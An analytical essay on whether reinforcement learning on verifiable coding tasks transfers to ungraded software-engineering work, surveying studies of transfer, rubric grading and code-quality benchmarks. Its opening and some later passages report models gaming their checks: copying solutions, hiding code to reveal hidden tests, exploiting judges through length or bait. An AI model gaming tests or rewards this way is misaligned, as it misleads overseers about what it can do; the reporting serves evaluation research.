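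Models also learned to cheat. In about 4% of attempts, a Qwen model found a copy of the solution, and those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. The team then added an automatic judge of task quality and a monitor to check how the model reached its answer. On three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the rate solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. If both are shares of the same tasks, the total fell from about 69% to 61%, which on its own would make the better model look worse.

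Cheating can make a measurement nearly useless. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's 50% time horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if it excludes them, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do.

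The Qwen Team concludes from its own experience that checking code has become harder than writing it, which reverses the old assumption in computing. It argues that a good check must be practical to run at training scale, true to what the user wants, and hard to fool, and that the usual methods meet only two of these three requirements. Tests scale and are fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what users want. AI judges scale and cover more, but models learn to exploit them. Human experts are hard to fool and can judge whether code does what the user wants, but they are too slow. The team argues that no fixed check stays good enough as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their checks.

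This is convincing for the lower rows of the table, and for new features that nobody has fully described. It is much less true where a trusted program already exists, because comparing two outputs, as MirrorCode does, is still far easier than writing the program that produces them. The team's results also give some reason for optimism about the rows in between. For web pages, the team uses a judge that opens the page in a browser and tries it out. This judge was harder for models to fool than one that only read the code, whose verdict could be affected by the code's length.

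For some software, a program verifier provides a stricter check than any test, because it proves that the code meets a formal specification for every possible input, while tests try only some. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) used a verifier as the reward in training and gave partial credit for each part of the proof that succeeded. On DafnyBench, a benchmark of such proofs, the share of newly written programs that passed rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. Even with a verifier, the training needed a second check to reject programs that changed the specification or assumed what they were supposed to prove. Brooks's objection to such proofs also still applies, since a verifier could prove that the shop adds up its prices correctly in every case even if the specification never mentioned currency.

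## Whether skill trained on verifiable work carries over to the rest

RLVR on code can improve the design documents a model writes only through transfer, in which training on some tasks also improves performance on others. The strength of this transfer determines how far apart the two sides' forecasts are.

In the shop example, a model that handled each of three ungraded steps correctly 90% of the time got all three right in 73% of jobs. Suppose further RLVR halves its error rate on graded work three times. If the model improves just as much on the ungraded steps, its error rate on each falls from 10% to 1.25%, and it gets all three right in 96% of jobs. If that error rate halves only once, it gets all three right in 86% of jobs, and if nothing transfers, it stays at 73%. Patel should expect a much later date than Amodei if transfer is weak, but roughly the same date if it is strong, because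 practice at coding would then also produce the general ability that Patel thinks the job needs.

### What Amodei, Mechanize and Greenblatt expect

Amodei is optimistic because he thinks reinforcement learning is repeating the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 as it moves from mathematics competitions to code and many other tasks. In his interview with Patel, he recalled that GPT-1 was trained on about a billion words, mostly fan fiction. GPT-2 was trained on a broad collection of web pages, and when he gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression on an example it had never seen. On this view, a company doesn't need a training environment for every skill, only enough variety for the model to generalise.

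The comparison has two weaknesses. First, GPT-2 was more than ten times the size of GPT-1, so variety was not the only thing that changed. Second, pretraining scores a model the same way on every kind of text, so the model can train on the memos and design discussions in a broad collection of web pages. RLVR can only become broader by adding tasks that a program can grade, which excludes writing design documents.

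Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize make the same comparison, but they wrote in 2025 that reinforcement learning still produced models that were very good at their training tasks and generalised poorly beyond them.

Greenblatt is more doubtful about taste, by which he means good judgment in cases that aren't straightforward. In his Redwood Research post, he estimates that taste is improving substantially more slowly than models' general ability to carry out tasks. He suggests that taste comes mostly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same domain, and doesn't transfer well between domains. Since he thinks pretraining advances perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI overall, taste would lag wherever companies can't train it directly. In his experience, poor taste is often the main obstacle on loosely specified software tasks and also lowers code quality on tightly specified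 ones.

Greenblatt calls this "one story" and bases it mostly on his own work with agents. He often made up for their poor taste by having them do a project much more thoroughly, which meant a lot of low-value work. But he also thought pretraining might advance unusually fast in 2026, and taste could then improve quickly.

Training a model on mathematics alone can't refute Amodei's theory, because he would expect such narrow training to generalise poorly, as GPT-1's did. A better test would be to train on a wider range of verifiable tasks and see whether ungraded work improves. Amodei's theory predicts that it will, while Greenblatt's predicts very little improvement.

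### Training on mathematics and testing on other work

Most controlled experiments train on mathematics, where checking an answer is even easier than running tests. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) took two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model that had only been pretrained, and trained both solely on mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning on one copy, rewarding correct answers, and supervised fine-tuning on the other, teaching it to imitate worked solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B.

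| Test (scores in %) | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| CoQA (questions within a conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics made the model better at programming and far better at planning, without harming the other skills in the table. Fine-tuning on the same problems improved planning just as much but made the model much worse at conversation and following instructions. This is probably because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, which keeps it close to what it could already do, whereas fine-tuning trains it to imitate another model's writing. Huan and colleagues found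 that reinforcement learning changed the model's token probabilities much less than fine-tuning did.

They summarise transfer as a ratio:

transfer index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain on mathematics).

On tasks that need little reasoning, the reinforcement-learning model's relative gain was 29% of its relative gain in mathematics, which gives an index of 29. Without CoQA, where the score almost tripled from a very low start, the index falls to about 5. Some of the CoQA gain may come from the model learning to answer questions as a test expects, since a model fresh from pretraining has had no practice at this. Instruction following, the skill in the table closest to working out what a customer wants, hardly changed.

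Other experiments showed less transfer. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, scores rose by 2.9 percentage points on the kinds of task the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 points on other kinds. Training on mathematics, code or both raised scores in both subjects but lowered scores on legal, medical and financial questions by 0.3 points.

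Hu and colleagues also trained a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, on 40,000 mathematics problems. Its mathematics scores rose by 3.1 points and its other scores fell by 1.8, and the gap widened as training went on. When they started from a different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the non-mathematics scores rose by 1.4 points, so the harm depended on the model. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that mathematics training had little effect on programming and science and made the largest models worse at logic puzzles.

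The two studies started with different models, which may explain much of their disagreement. Huan and colleagues used a model that had never been trained with reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues used a small model that had already learned to reason step by step from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Training on mathematics may teach a model to work through a problem before answering, which helps with almost everything, but a model can gain this benefit only once. If so, the large gains Huan and colleagues found overstate what more RLVR would do for today's leading models, which already reason step by step.

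### Does it improve open-ended answers?

Legal and medical questions in these tests still have correct answers, so Yin, Fu and colleagues' *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) is a useful addition because it tested open-ended conversation, where there is no correct answer to check. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the grader. A verifier checked the final answers to mathematics problems and to a broader set of questions, mostly in science and engineering. For chat prompts, they used a reward model, which is a separate model trained on people's preferences to score responses.

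| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Broader questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The chat columns give the percentage of cases in which an AI judge preferred the model's answer to another model's. On AlpacaEval 2, training on mathematics alone produced 45% of the gain that training directly on chat did, and on Arena-Hard it produced 71%. This supports Amodei's claim that skill transfers to work no program can grade, and the transfer is substantial.

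But it stops early. General-Reasoner, a model of the same size from another team, trained on 46 times as many of the broader questions and scored 30.3 and 65.0 on the two chat tests, about the same as training on mathematics alone did. This result comes closest to testing whether training on broader questions helps a model generalise, and it is evidence against Amodei's view. However, the model has only 4 billion weights, and all the questions have short answers, so the training is less varied than what Amodei describes.

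In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) found that models trained on mathematics did badly on WildBench, a chat test scored from −100 to 100. One of them, SimpleRL-Zoo, scored 4.9, while a model of the same size that they trained on chat scored 31.0. But Qwen2.5-7B, the raw model that SimpleRL-Zoo started from, scored −65.8, so training on mathematics had probably helped a great deal before the improvement stopped. This makes the result weaker evidence against transfer than it first appears. The comparison is rough because the teams used different methods and some of the other mathematics models learned by imitation, but it fits Yin and colleagues' results and the idea of a large gain that comes only once.

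### Why the same training can help one task and harm another

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the mathematics experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. On many tasks outside mathematics, one model's score rose and the other's fell after training on the same data. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training data improved its coding but did not raise its scores on every task.

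They explain this by separating the choice of a strategy from carrying it out. Reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model chooses each strategy. On 240 questions with 16 attempts each, training reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts, so training didn't only narrow the range of strategies.

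In their mathematical model, training eventually leaves only the strategies that the training tasks favour, in their original proportions. If S is the set of strategies that survive and V is the set that would work on a new task, the chance of choosing a strategy that works becomes

P(S and V) / P(S),

where P is the probability before training. An invented example shows what this means for an engineer's work. Before training, a coding model responds to a request by writing code at once half the time, looking for difficult cases first 30% of the time, and asking the customer a question 20% of the time. The first two approaches work equally well on the training tasks, where there is no customer to ask, so only those two survive. If a new task requires looking for difficult cases, the model's chance of choosing well rises from 30% to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. If the task requires asking the customer,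 its chance falls from 20% to zero.

Real training is less extreme, and the model makes strong simplifying assumptions, but it shows a plausible danger for ungraded engineering work. Strategies that pass tests overlap a lot with good engineering, but some of the job's most useful habits, such as questioning the request, get no reward in a training environment where the request is always complete.

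### Agents that learn to finish the job

Answering questions and chat prompts is far from what an engineer does in a day. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) studied longer work in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a large open coding model, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. The reward was the share of requested checks that passed, so passing 3 of 12 earned 0.25, but it was zero if the change broke any test of existing behaviour.

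The trained model improved on all six outside coding benchmarks. On DeepSWE, which involves adding new features to existing projects, its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. On SWE-Marathon, whose tasks are far longer than any in the training set, it solved 5 of 20, up from 1. Each result comes from a single run, but the combined improvement is too large to attribute to chance.

The change in how the model worked is more relevant to the rest of the job. On a task with 20 requirements, the original model built nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all 137. In the runs Mehta and colleagues read, the trained model also based its tests on the requirements rather than on its own code, and it noted what had to stay unchanged before editing anything. When a task required a program to decompress files but included no examples,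 it first wrote a compressor to make some.

These habits would help with ungraded work too. A model that keeps track of 20 requirements in code may well do the same in a design document. But the training tasks stated every requirement in detail, so they rewarded the model for meeting a complete specification and gave it no practice at noticing missing requirements. All six benchmarks also use programs to grade the work. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a model, a stage of about 4,000 coding-agent tasks left instruction following and mathematics almost unchanged, though instruction following was already at 96% and had little room to improve.

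In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None involved software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult changes to real programs, rose by 5.8 percentage points. The trained model reread less and wrote shorter patches, and the share of its attempts that included formal tests nearly doubled. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports similar gains on five outside evaluations. It cautions that explicit rewards for effort account for some of the changes and that the evidence does not prove a broader mechanism.

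Both studies of agents come from Surge AI, which makes training tasks and so benefits if they are widely useful. Programs graded the office tasks too, so the results show transfer between two kinds of verifiable work, which is still more than a sceptic of narrow training might expect.

Several experiments suggest that skills transfer to code more easily than from it. In Yin and colleagues' table, chat training raised code scores as much as mathematics training did, but mathematics training raised chat scores much less. Hu and colleagues found that training on science, law and similar subjects improved mathematics, but training on mathematics or code didn't improve those subjects. Amodei's forecast depends on transfer in the harder direction, from code to everything else. This gives AI companies a reason to train directly on open-ended work, if they can find a way to grade it.

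### Does variety or realism matter more?

Mechanize expects better environments to fix narrow competence, and some evidence from graded tasks supports this. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) trained a coding model on simple tasks, such as exploring code and reasoning about it. The model improved at fixing bugs, writing tests and building libraries, although it had trained on none of these. *REASONING GYM* (2025) found that a small model trained on games improved by 21.8% on algebra, even though it remained poor at the games.

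Realism in training environments seems to matter less than Mechanize's complaint about missing workplace software suggests. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) compared environments for training agents. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared a model for simulated science experiments better than a more realistic household environment did. The amount of information in the environment and the amount of planning it required mattered most. Letting the model reason step by step during training also helped preserve its other skills. If this holds for software engineering, a demanding puzzle could be more useful for training than a faithful copy of Slack, though a model still couldn't learn from the puzzle what a shop owner meant by "accept bank transfers".

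### Grading work that has no tests

Instead of relying on transfer, a company can build a grader for ungraded work and train on that work directly. The oldest method uses human preference data. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. A standard version assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If one design document scores a point more than another, the reward model is predicting a 73% chance that a person would prefer it. Training then pushes the model to write documents that score higher.

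*Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a different grader for creative writing, a judge that critiques two texts and picks the better one. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark. Across seven open-ended benchmarks, two models trained this way scored an average of 2.6 and 3.3 points higher than they did when trained with human feedback. A company could train a model on design the same way, by asking it which of two designs a team chose, though picking the better of two finished designs is easier than creating either.

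Rubric grading breaks the judgement into smaller questions. For the shop's bank-transfer project, an experienced engineer might write five criteria for the design document. An AI judge decides whether each document meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points.

| Criterion | Points | Document A, four pages | Document B, one page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says what the change will and will not cover | 2 | 2 | 2 |
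| Says what happens to an order while a transfer is on its way | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Compares at least two designs and gives a reason for the choice | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Explains how to test the change | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains how to undo the release | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 6 |

Document A proposes a new database table for bank transfers, next to the existing one for card payments. It compares this with an alternative no engineer would consider, but the judge accepts the comparison. Document B keeps all payments in one table and doesn't discuss alternatives. Two years later, the owner wants to add a third way to pay. With design A, an engineer has to create another table and change every sales report, while with design B she only has to add one value to a list. Many engineers would choose B, but A scores clearly higher on the rubric.

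Training would reinforce the mistake. If two other attempts score 7 and 5, the average of all four is 7, which puts A 3 points above it and B 1 point below. The model would then become more likely to write documents that, like A, include an alternative nobody would choose.

The engineer could add a criterion that a third payment method must not require a new table. But she has to foresee the problem first, so the rubric reflects her taste, and the model learns to satisfy the rubric. To design well for a customer whose project has no rubric, the model would still have to transfer what it learned, though this is a much smaller step than going from passing tests to writing design documents.

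Random errors in a judge's scores largely cancel out over thousands of attempts, but a consistent preference for length doesn't. Suppose a judge approves criteria more readily in longer documents, adding half a point per page on average. A model could then gain 3 points by adding six pages, as much as it would gain from an honest comparison of designs. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes length as a classic way for models to exploit a learned reward, and adds that preferences from people who aren't experts can't certify expert quality.

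The judge also reads the document on the day the model writes it, before anyone knows how the design will turn out. A company could collect old design documents and record which designs its teams later had to replace. That would give some information about outcomes, but examples would be few and slow to arrive, and a good design can fail because the business changed.

Rubrics should work better for things a document either contains or doesn't, such as a plan for undoing the release, so they would probably do more to prevent bad design documents than to produce good ones.

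### How well do these graders work?

Mehta and colleagues report that expert rubrics have helped with instruction following. In earlier work, their group rewarded a model for the share of expert-written criteria it met in single replies. The largest improvement came in long conversations, where the model's score for remembering earlier instructions rose by 22.1 percentage points. Engineers do need to remember what a customer said earlier, but a list of criteria can check this much more easily than it can check design.

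Learned reward models have produced large gains in chat, but the gains depend heavily on the choice of reward model. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained the same Llama model with different reward models, it scored 38.1 on WildBench with their usual one and −5.9 with a weaker one. A newer and stronger reward model raised the score to 40.9, but the Llama model's score on a test of general knowledge fell to 47.7%, from 61.1% before this training. Training a model on design documents this way could therefore improve the style of the documents it writes while erasing some of the knowledge that design work requires.

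Bhaskar and colleagues also report that their reward model did better on chat than earlier methods based on checklists. Checklists could still be better for engineering, where a missing requirement matters more than it usually does in conversation. Their models also learned some tricks. Those that answered directly overused surface features such as bullet lists, while those that reasoned first were more likely to use subtler tricks, such as baiting the reader to engage.

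Much of this evidence uses AI judges both to provide the training reward and to measure the results. If both favour long or polished answers, training will look more successful than it is. When Yin and colleagues corrected Arena-Hard for length and formatting, the chat-trained model still won 77.0% of comparisons and the mathematics-trained model 62.8%, so style explains little of the gap. Bhaskar and colleagues had some of the answers compared by people, who also preferred the trained model. These checks make it likely that the chat gains are real, but they don't show that an AI judge can recognise a good software design, which is harder to assess than a helpful reply.

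### Why released models can't settle the question

None of the experiments above tested design documents, code review or gathering requirements. They support transfer between mathematics and code, among coding tasks, and from office work to code. There is evidence that small models improve substantially at open-ended writing early in verifiable training, but little after that. Nearly all the models tested were much smaller than the leading ones, and larger models may transfer more. Hu and colleagues saw no sign of this among the sizes they compared, but those were all small.

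The leading models have improved at much more than passing tests. AI companies keep their training tasks secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of this improvement carried over from verifiable work. Amodei may be right that some of it did, and he has seen results that outsiders haven't. But he also says reinforcement learning is moving to many other tasks, and he told Patel that pretraining was still producing gains. If a new version of Claude writes better design documents, the improvement may come from training on code, from better pretraining, or from training on design documents graded against a rubric.

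Even open models rarely allow a clean comparison. Hu and colleagues began with 466 open models, confirmed that 31 had been trained with reinforcement learning, and kept only those with public training data. Many of these had been trained on a mixture of subjects, so they also ran their own experiments.

An AI company could answer the question by training two copies of a large model in the same way, except that one never practises writing, design or code review. Experienced engineers could then compare the two copies' design documents without knowing which copy wrote which. If the copy without that practice did nearly as well, the result would strongly support Amodei's theory.

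It matters a lot to a forecaster whether a coding agent's gains come from transfer or direct training, though a company that only wants to sell a better agent has little reason to care. Transfer would improve many ungraded parts of the job at once, including parts nobody had thought to train. With direct training, each part would improve only after someone built a grader for it, so progress would depend on how quickly people could write down what good work looks like.

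## How good models are at the parts that tests do not grade

Experienced engineers can judge a model's ungraded skills by reviewing its work, whether those skills came from transfer or from direct training. METR (2026) asked maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project and decide which changes go in, to review AI-written patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. METR concluded that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these patches, even after allowing for how inconsistent human reviewers are.

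### Would the maintainers accept it?

Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 real issues. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. Of the patches, 265 had passed the automatic tests. METR also included 31 that had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good work, and found that they were for only one of the 27 issues those patches covered.

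METR mixed 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally accepted in with the models' patches. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, and the unadjusted scores were 35 points below.

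The adjustment may slightly overstate the share of good patches, because it assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accepted 10% of the bad ones, the same 34% would mean that 41% of the patches were good, not 50%.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, which was that the patch didn't fix the problem, that it broke other code, or that the code was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Some patches that passed the tests didn't work, so taste doesn't explain the whole gap. The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude Opus 4 didn't get many more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many that would once have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

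METR doesn't claim that models are incapable of passing review. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor would read the maintainer's objections and try again, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which favoured the models. The human fixes also changed only about 17 lines on average, which leaves little room for good or bad design.

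METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers larger tasks, which had taken people between 20 minutes and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 of them, from two big projects with high standards, and passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 attempts and found none ready to merge, including four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or incorrect documentation, and three broke formatting or similar rules. METR guessed that a person would need 26 minutes to repair one of these four, about a third of the average time the original work took. If that is right, a rejected patch can still save a lot of time, though the estimate leaves out the time spent finding what is wrong.

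### What has changed since Sonnet 4.5

Sonnet 4.5 is now more than a year old, and METR's data don't show a trend reliable enough to extend to newer models. Acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was only 4 points, with a very large margin of error. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

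*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and listed what they would look for in review. Some of these criteria are blockers, which would stop them from merging the patch. Programs check the criteria that can be automated, including whether the agent's own tests fail on the old code, as they should. A language model judges qualities such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted share of the points.

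One task was to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 called the new function for the first line and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

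In June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150. A passing patch can score at most 100%, so Opus 4.8 must have cleared every blocker in at least 34% of its attempts at the 100 hardest tasks.

Newer models do considerably better. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 5 at 53.4 in July and Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6 by October, both on the 100 hardest tasks. These scores are for version 1.1 of the benchmark, so changes to it may explain some of the rise since June. Cognition has since moved its public leaderboard to version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

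METR's figure of one half is therefore probably too high for small fixes by today's best models, but it would take a new round of blind review to know by how much. FrontierCode can't show this because it measures agreement with criteria that maintainers wrote in advance, and a maintainer reading the actual patch may object to something that isn't on the list.

### When agents have to extend their own code

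Bad structure causes most of its trouble later, after a reviewer has looked at the patch. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) therefore has agents build on their own earlier code. In each of 36 problems, the agent writes a program and then extends it in several stages, 196 in all. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool for searching Python files, then makes it handle two more languages, search by code structure, repair what it finds, and finally handle three more languages. An agent that wrote Python's rules into every part of the program at the start has a lot to rewrite.

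The agent never sees the tests. At each stage it gets only the new description and its own code, without its earlier conversation. Orlanski and colleagues compute two measures of quality. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. *Erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions. To calculate it they give each function a mass,

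mass = C × √L,

where C is the number of independent paths through the function and L is its length in lines. Erosion is then the mass of all functions with C above 10, divided by the total mass.

Suppose a program has one large function with 16 paths and 100 lines, which gives it a mass of 160, and ten small functions, each with 4 paths, 25 lines and a mass of 20. The large function has 160 of the program's total mass of 360, so erosion is 44%. A new request then requires eight more branches. If the agent adds them to the large function, which grows to 24 paths and 144 lines, erosion rises to 288/488, or 59%. If it writes two more small functions instead, erosion falls to 160/400, or 40%, though both versions can pass the same tests.

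Across the 15 models in the paper, erosion rose during a problem in 77% of cases, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The models kept adding to functions that were already complicated, as in the first version of the example.

The November version of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard adds the autumn 2026 models. Snorkel AI sells data for training and testing AI and helped pay for the research.

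| Model and effort setting | Stages passing every test, old and new | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, high | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Average of 473 human projects | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

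The newest models write much less padding than their predecessors, and GPT-6 Astra writes less of it than the human average. The structure of their code has improved less. The effort setting also matters a great deal, and at medium effort Opus 5.5's erosion is 0.70.

The comparison with people is rough. The 473 projects are existing Python programs, from hobby projects to famous ones, and nobody had people solve the same 36 problems. Snorkel AI also lists more wasteful patterns than the 137 in the paper, so the human and newest AI figures may come from different sets of rules. Erosion and verbosity are stand-ins for how long the next change takes, which is what an engineer cares about. Still, little-known hobby projects have about the same erosion as famous ones, so the gap is unlikely to come from comparing agents with unusually well-kept software.

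The pass rates have hardly moved, although GPT-6 Astra is far ahead of GPT-5.5 on most other tests. A stage counts as passed only if the code passes every new test and every old one, so one early mistake can make all the later stages fail. If only the new tests are counted, GPT-6 Astra passes 32% of stages and GPT-5.5 passes 28%. The models may share a weakness that their makers haven't fixed. But since such different models all score about the same, some hidden tests may check for behavior that the description doesn't specify. Orlanski and colleagues reviewed their tests for this problem, though OpenAI has found overly strict tests even in carefully checked benchmarks.

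### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues also told some models which bad habits to avoid. With those instructions, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, which is about as good as the human projects or better. So a good part of the mess in its code is default behavior that a company could get rid of with similar instructions.

With the instruction, the share of stages passing every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. That is a difference of 11 stages out of 196, and some of it may be chance. The code started out better, but in most cases it still got worse from stage to stage. Of the three models given the instruction, only GPT-5.4 ended with better code than it began with.

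One objection is that quality matters less when no person has to read the code. In its 2025 update, METR takes this possibility seriously, since an AI can remember more and type faster, but thinks it somewhat unlikely because good structure becomes more useful as a project grows. SlopCodeBench provides some support for METR's view. From the first stage to the last, the average cost per stage more than doubled, and the share of attempts in which the agent got even the main features right fell from 65% to 36%. Later stages also involve larger programs, so bad structure can't explain the whole decline. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar case outside the laboratory, in which agents building a web browser made quick progress and then stalled because they could not extend their own code.

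There is less evidence on how AI has affected real projects over time. Orlanski and colleagues compared 321 of their human projects before and after January 2024, when agents were starting to spread. After that date, 59% had higher erosion, but the typical increase was only 0.014. They don't know which code an AI wrote, and projects tend to erode with age anyway, so this is very little evidence about technical debt (the future work that today's shortcuts create) in projects that AI has mostly written.

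### Finding what needs restructuring

Refactoring is the usual remedy for bad structure. Thillen and colleagues, from ETH Zürich and the company LogicStar, took 100 large refactorings that people had made in open-source projects, changing 92 files each on average. They gave the agents the original code with either a detailed or an open instruction. Detailed instructions explained the refactoring in about 1,900 characters. Open instructions named only an area to improve, in about 38 characters, roughly the length of "Tidy up how the app reads its settings".

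An agent scores zero if its changes break the project's tests. Otherwise, its score is the share of about 80 rules that its code satisfies. Each rule describes a pattern that the human refactoring introduced or removed.

| Instruction | GPT-5.2's score |
|---|---|
| Detailed | 69.6% |
| Open | 7.9% |
| Open, writing a plan first | 15.1% |
| Open, with the best of several plans picked for it | 20.6% |

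The other four agents scored between 11% and 34% with detailed instructions, mainly because they broke more tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often ran search-and-replace commands across the whole project, while GPT-5.2 made individual edits.

The open score of 7.9% measures agreement with one person's choice, so the drop from 69.6% doesn't prove that models can restructure code but can't tell what needs restructuring. Two good engineers given the same 38-character prompt would often choose differently, and Thillen and colleagues don't know how high a person would score. But they read a sample of the patches and found mistakes that no engineer would defend. In some cases the agent focused on a spelling mistake in a name and ignored the larger problem. In others it added a workaround to avoid updating hundreds of files.

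In earlier work that Thillen and colleagues cite, Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models spotted less than a fifth of the refactorings that people had proposed. But these results are old. In the spring, LogicStar's *CodeTaste* leaderboard still had only the five agents from the paper, none from the latest generation.

Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* tests newer models on 70 refactoring tasks that fall between the two kinds of instruction. Its engineers say what to extract or reorganise and leave the details to the agent. A solution must pass the tests and, as judged by Claude Opus 4.5, meet a list of requirements. Claude Fable 5 led in June 2026 with 55%, give or take 7 points.

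In Scale AI's simplest set-up, nearly all models passed the tests on 65% to 75% of tasks. They differed much more on the written requirements, which weaker models met on fewer than 35% of tasks and stronger ones on up to 55%. In a typical failure, a model moved some logic into a shared file but did not delete the original, leaving two copies. Scores on the requirements are rising quickly, and on 30 of the tasks, Anthropic's Opus models improved from under 20% to 45% in eight months. The model that judges the requirements comes from the same company as the leading models, which may help them a little, although most of the requirements are matters of fact.

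### Do models write good comments?

Whether Amodei is right that models already write good comments depends on what a comment is for. Here are two invented ones for the same line in the shop's payment code:

```
# Cancel the order after 72 hours.
cancel_unpaid_order(order, after_hours=72)

# Some bank transfers take two days. Cancelling sooner
# would put goods back on sale that the customer has paid for.
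cancel_unpaid_order(order, after_hours=72)
```

The first comment only repeats what an engineer could read in the code, and it becomes false if someone changes 72 to 48 without updating the comment. The second explains what would go wrong if she made that change, which stops her from making it. A model can write the first comment from the code alone. To write the second, it needs information about the slow transfers and has to work out that they are the reason for the number. If the reason was a promise the owner made to a supplier, the model can't include it unless somebody has told it about the promise.

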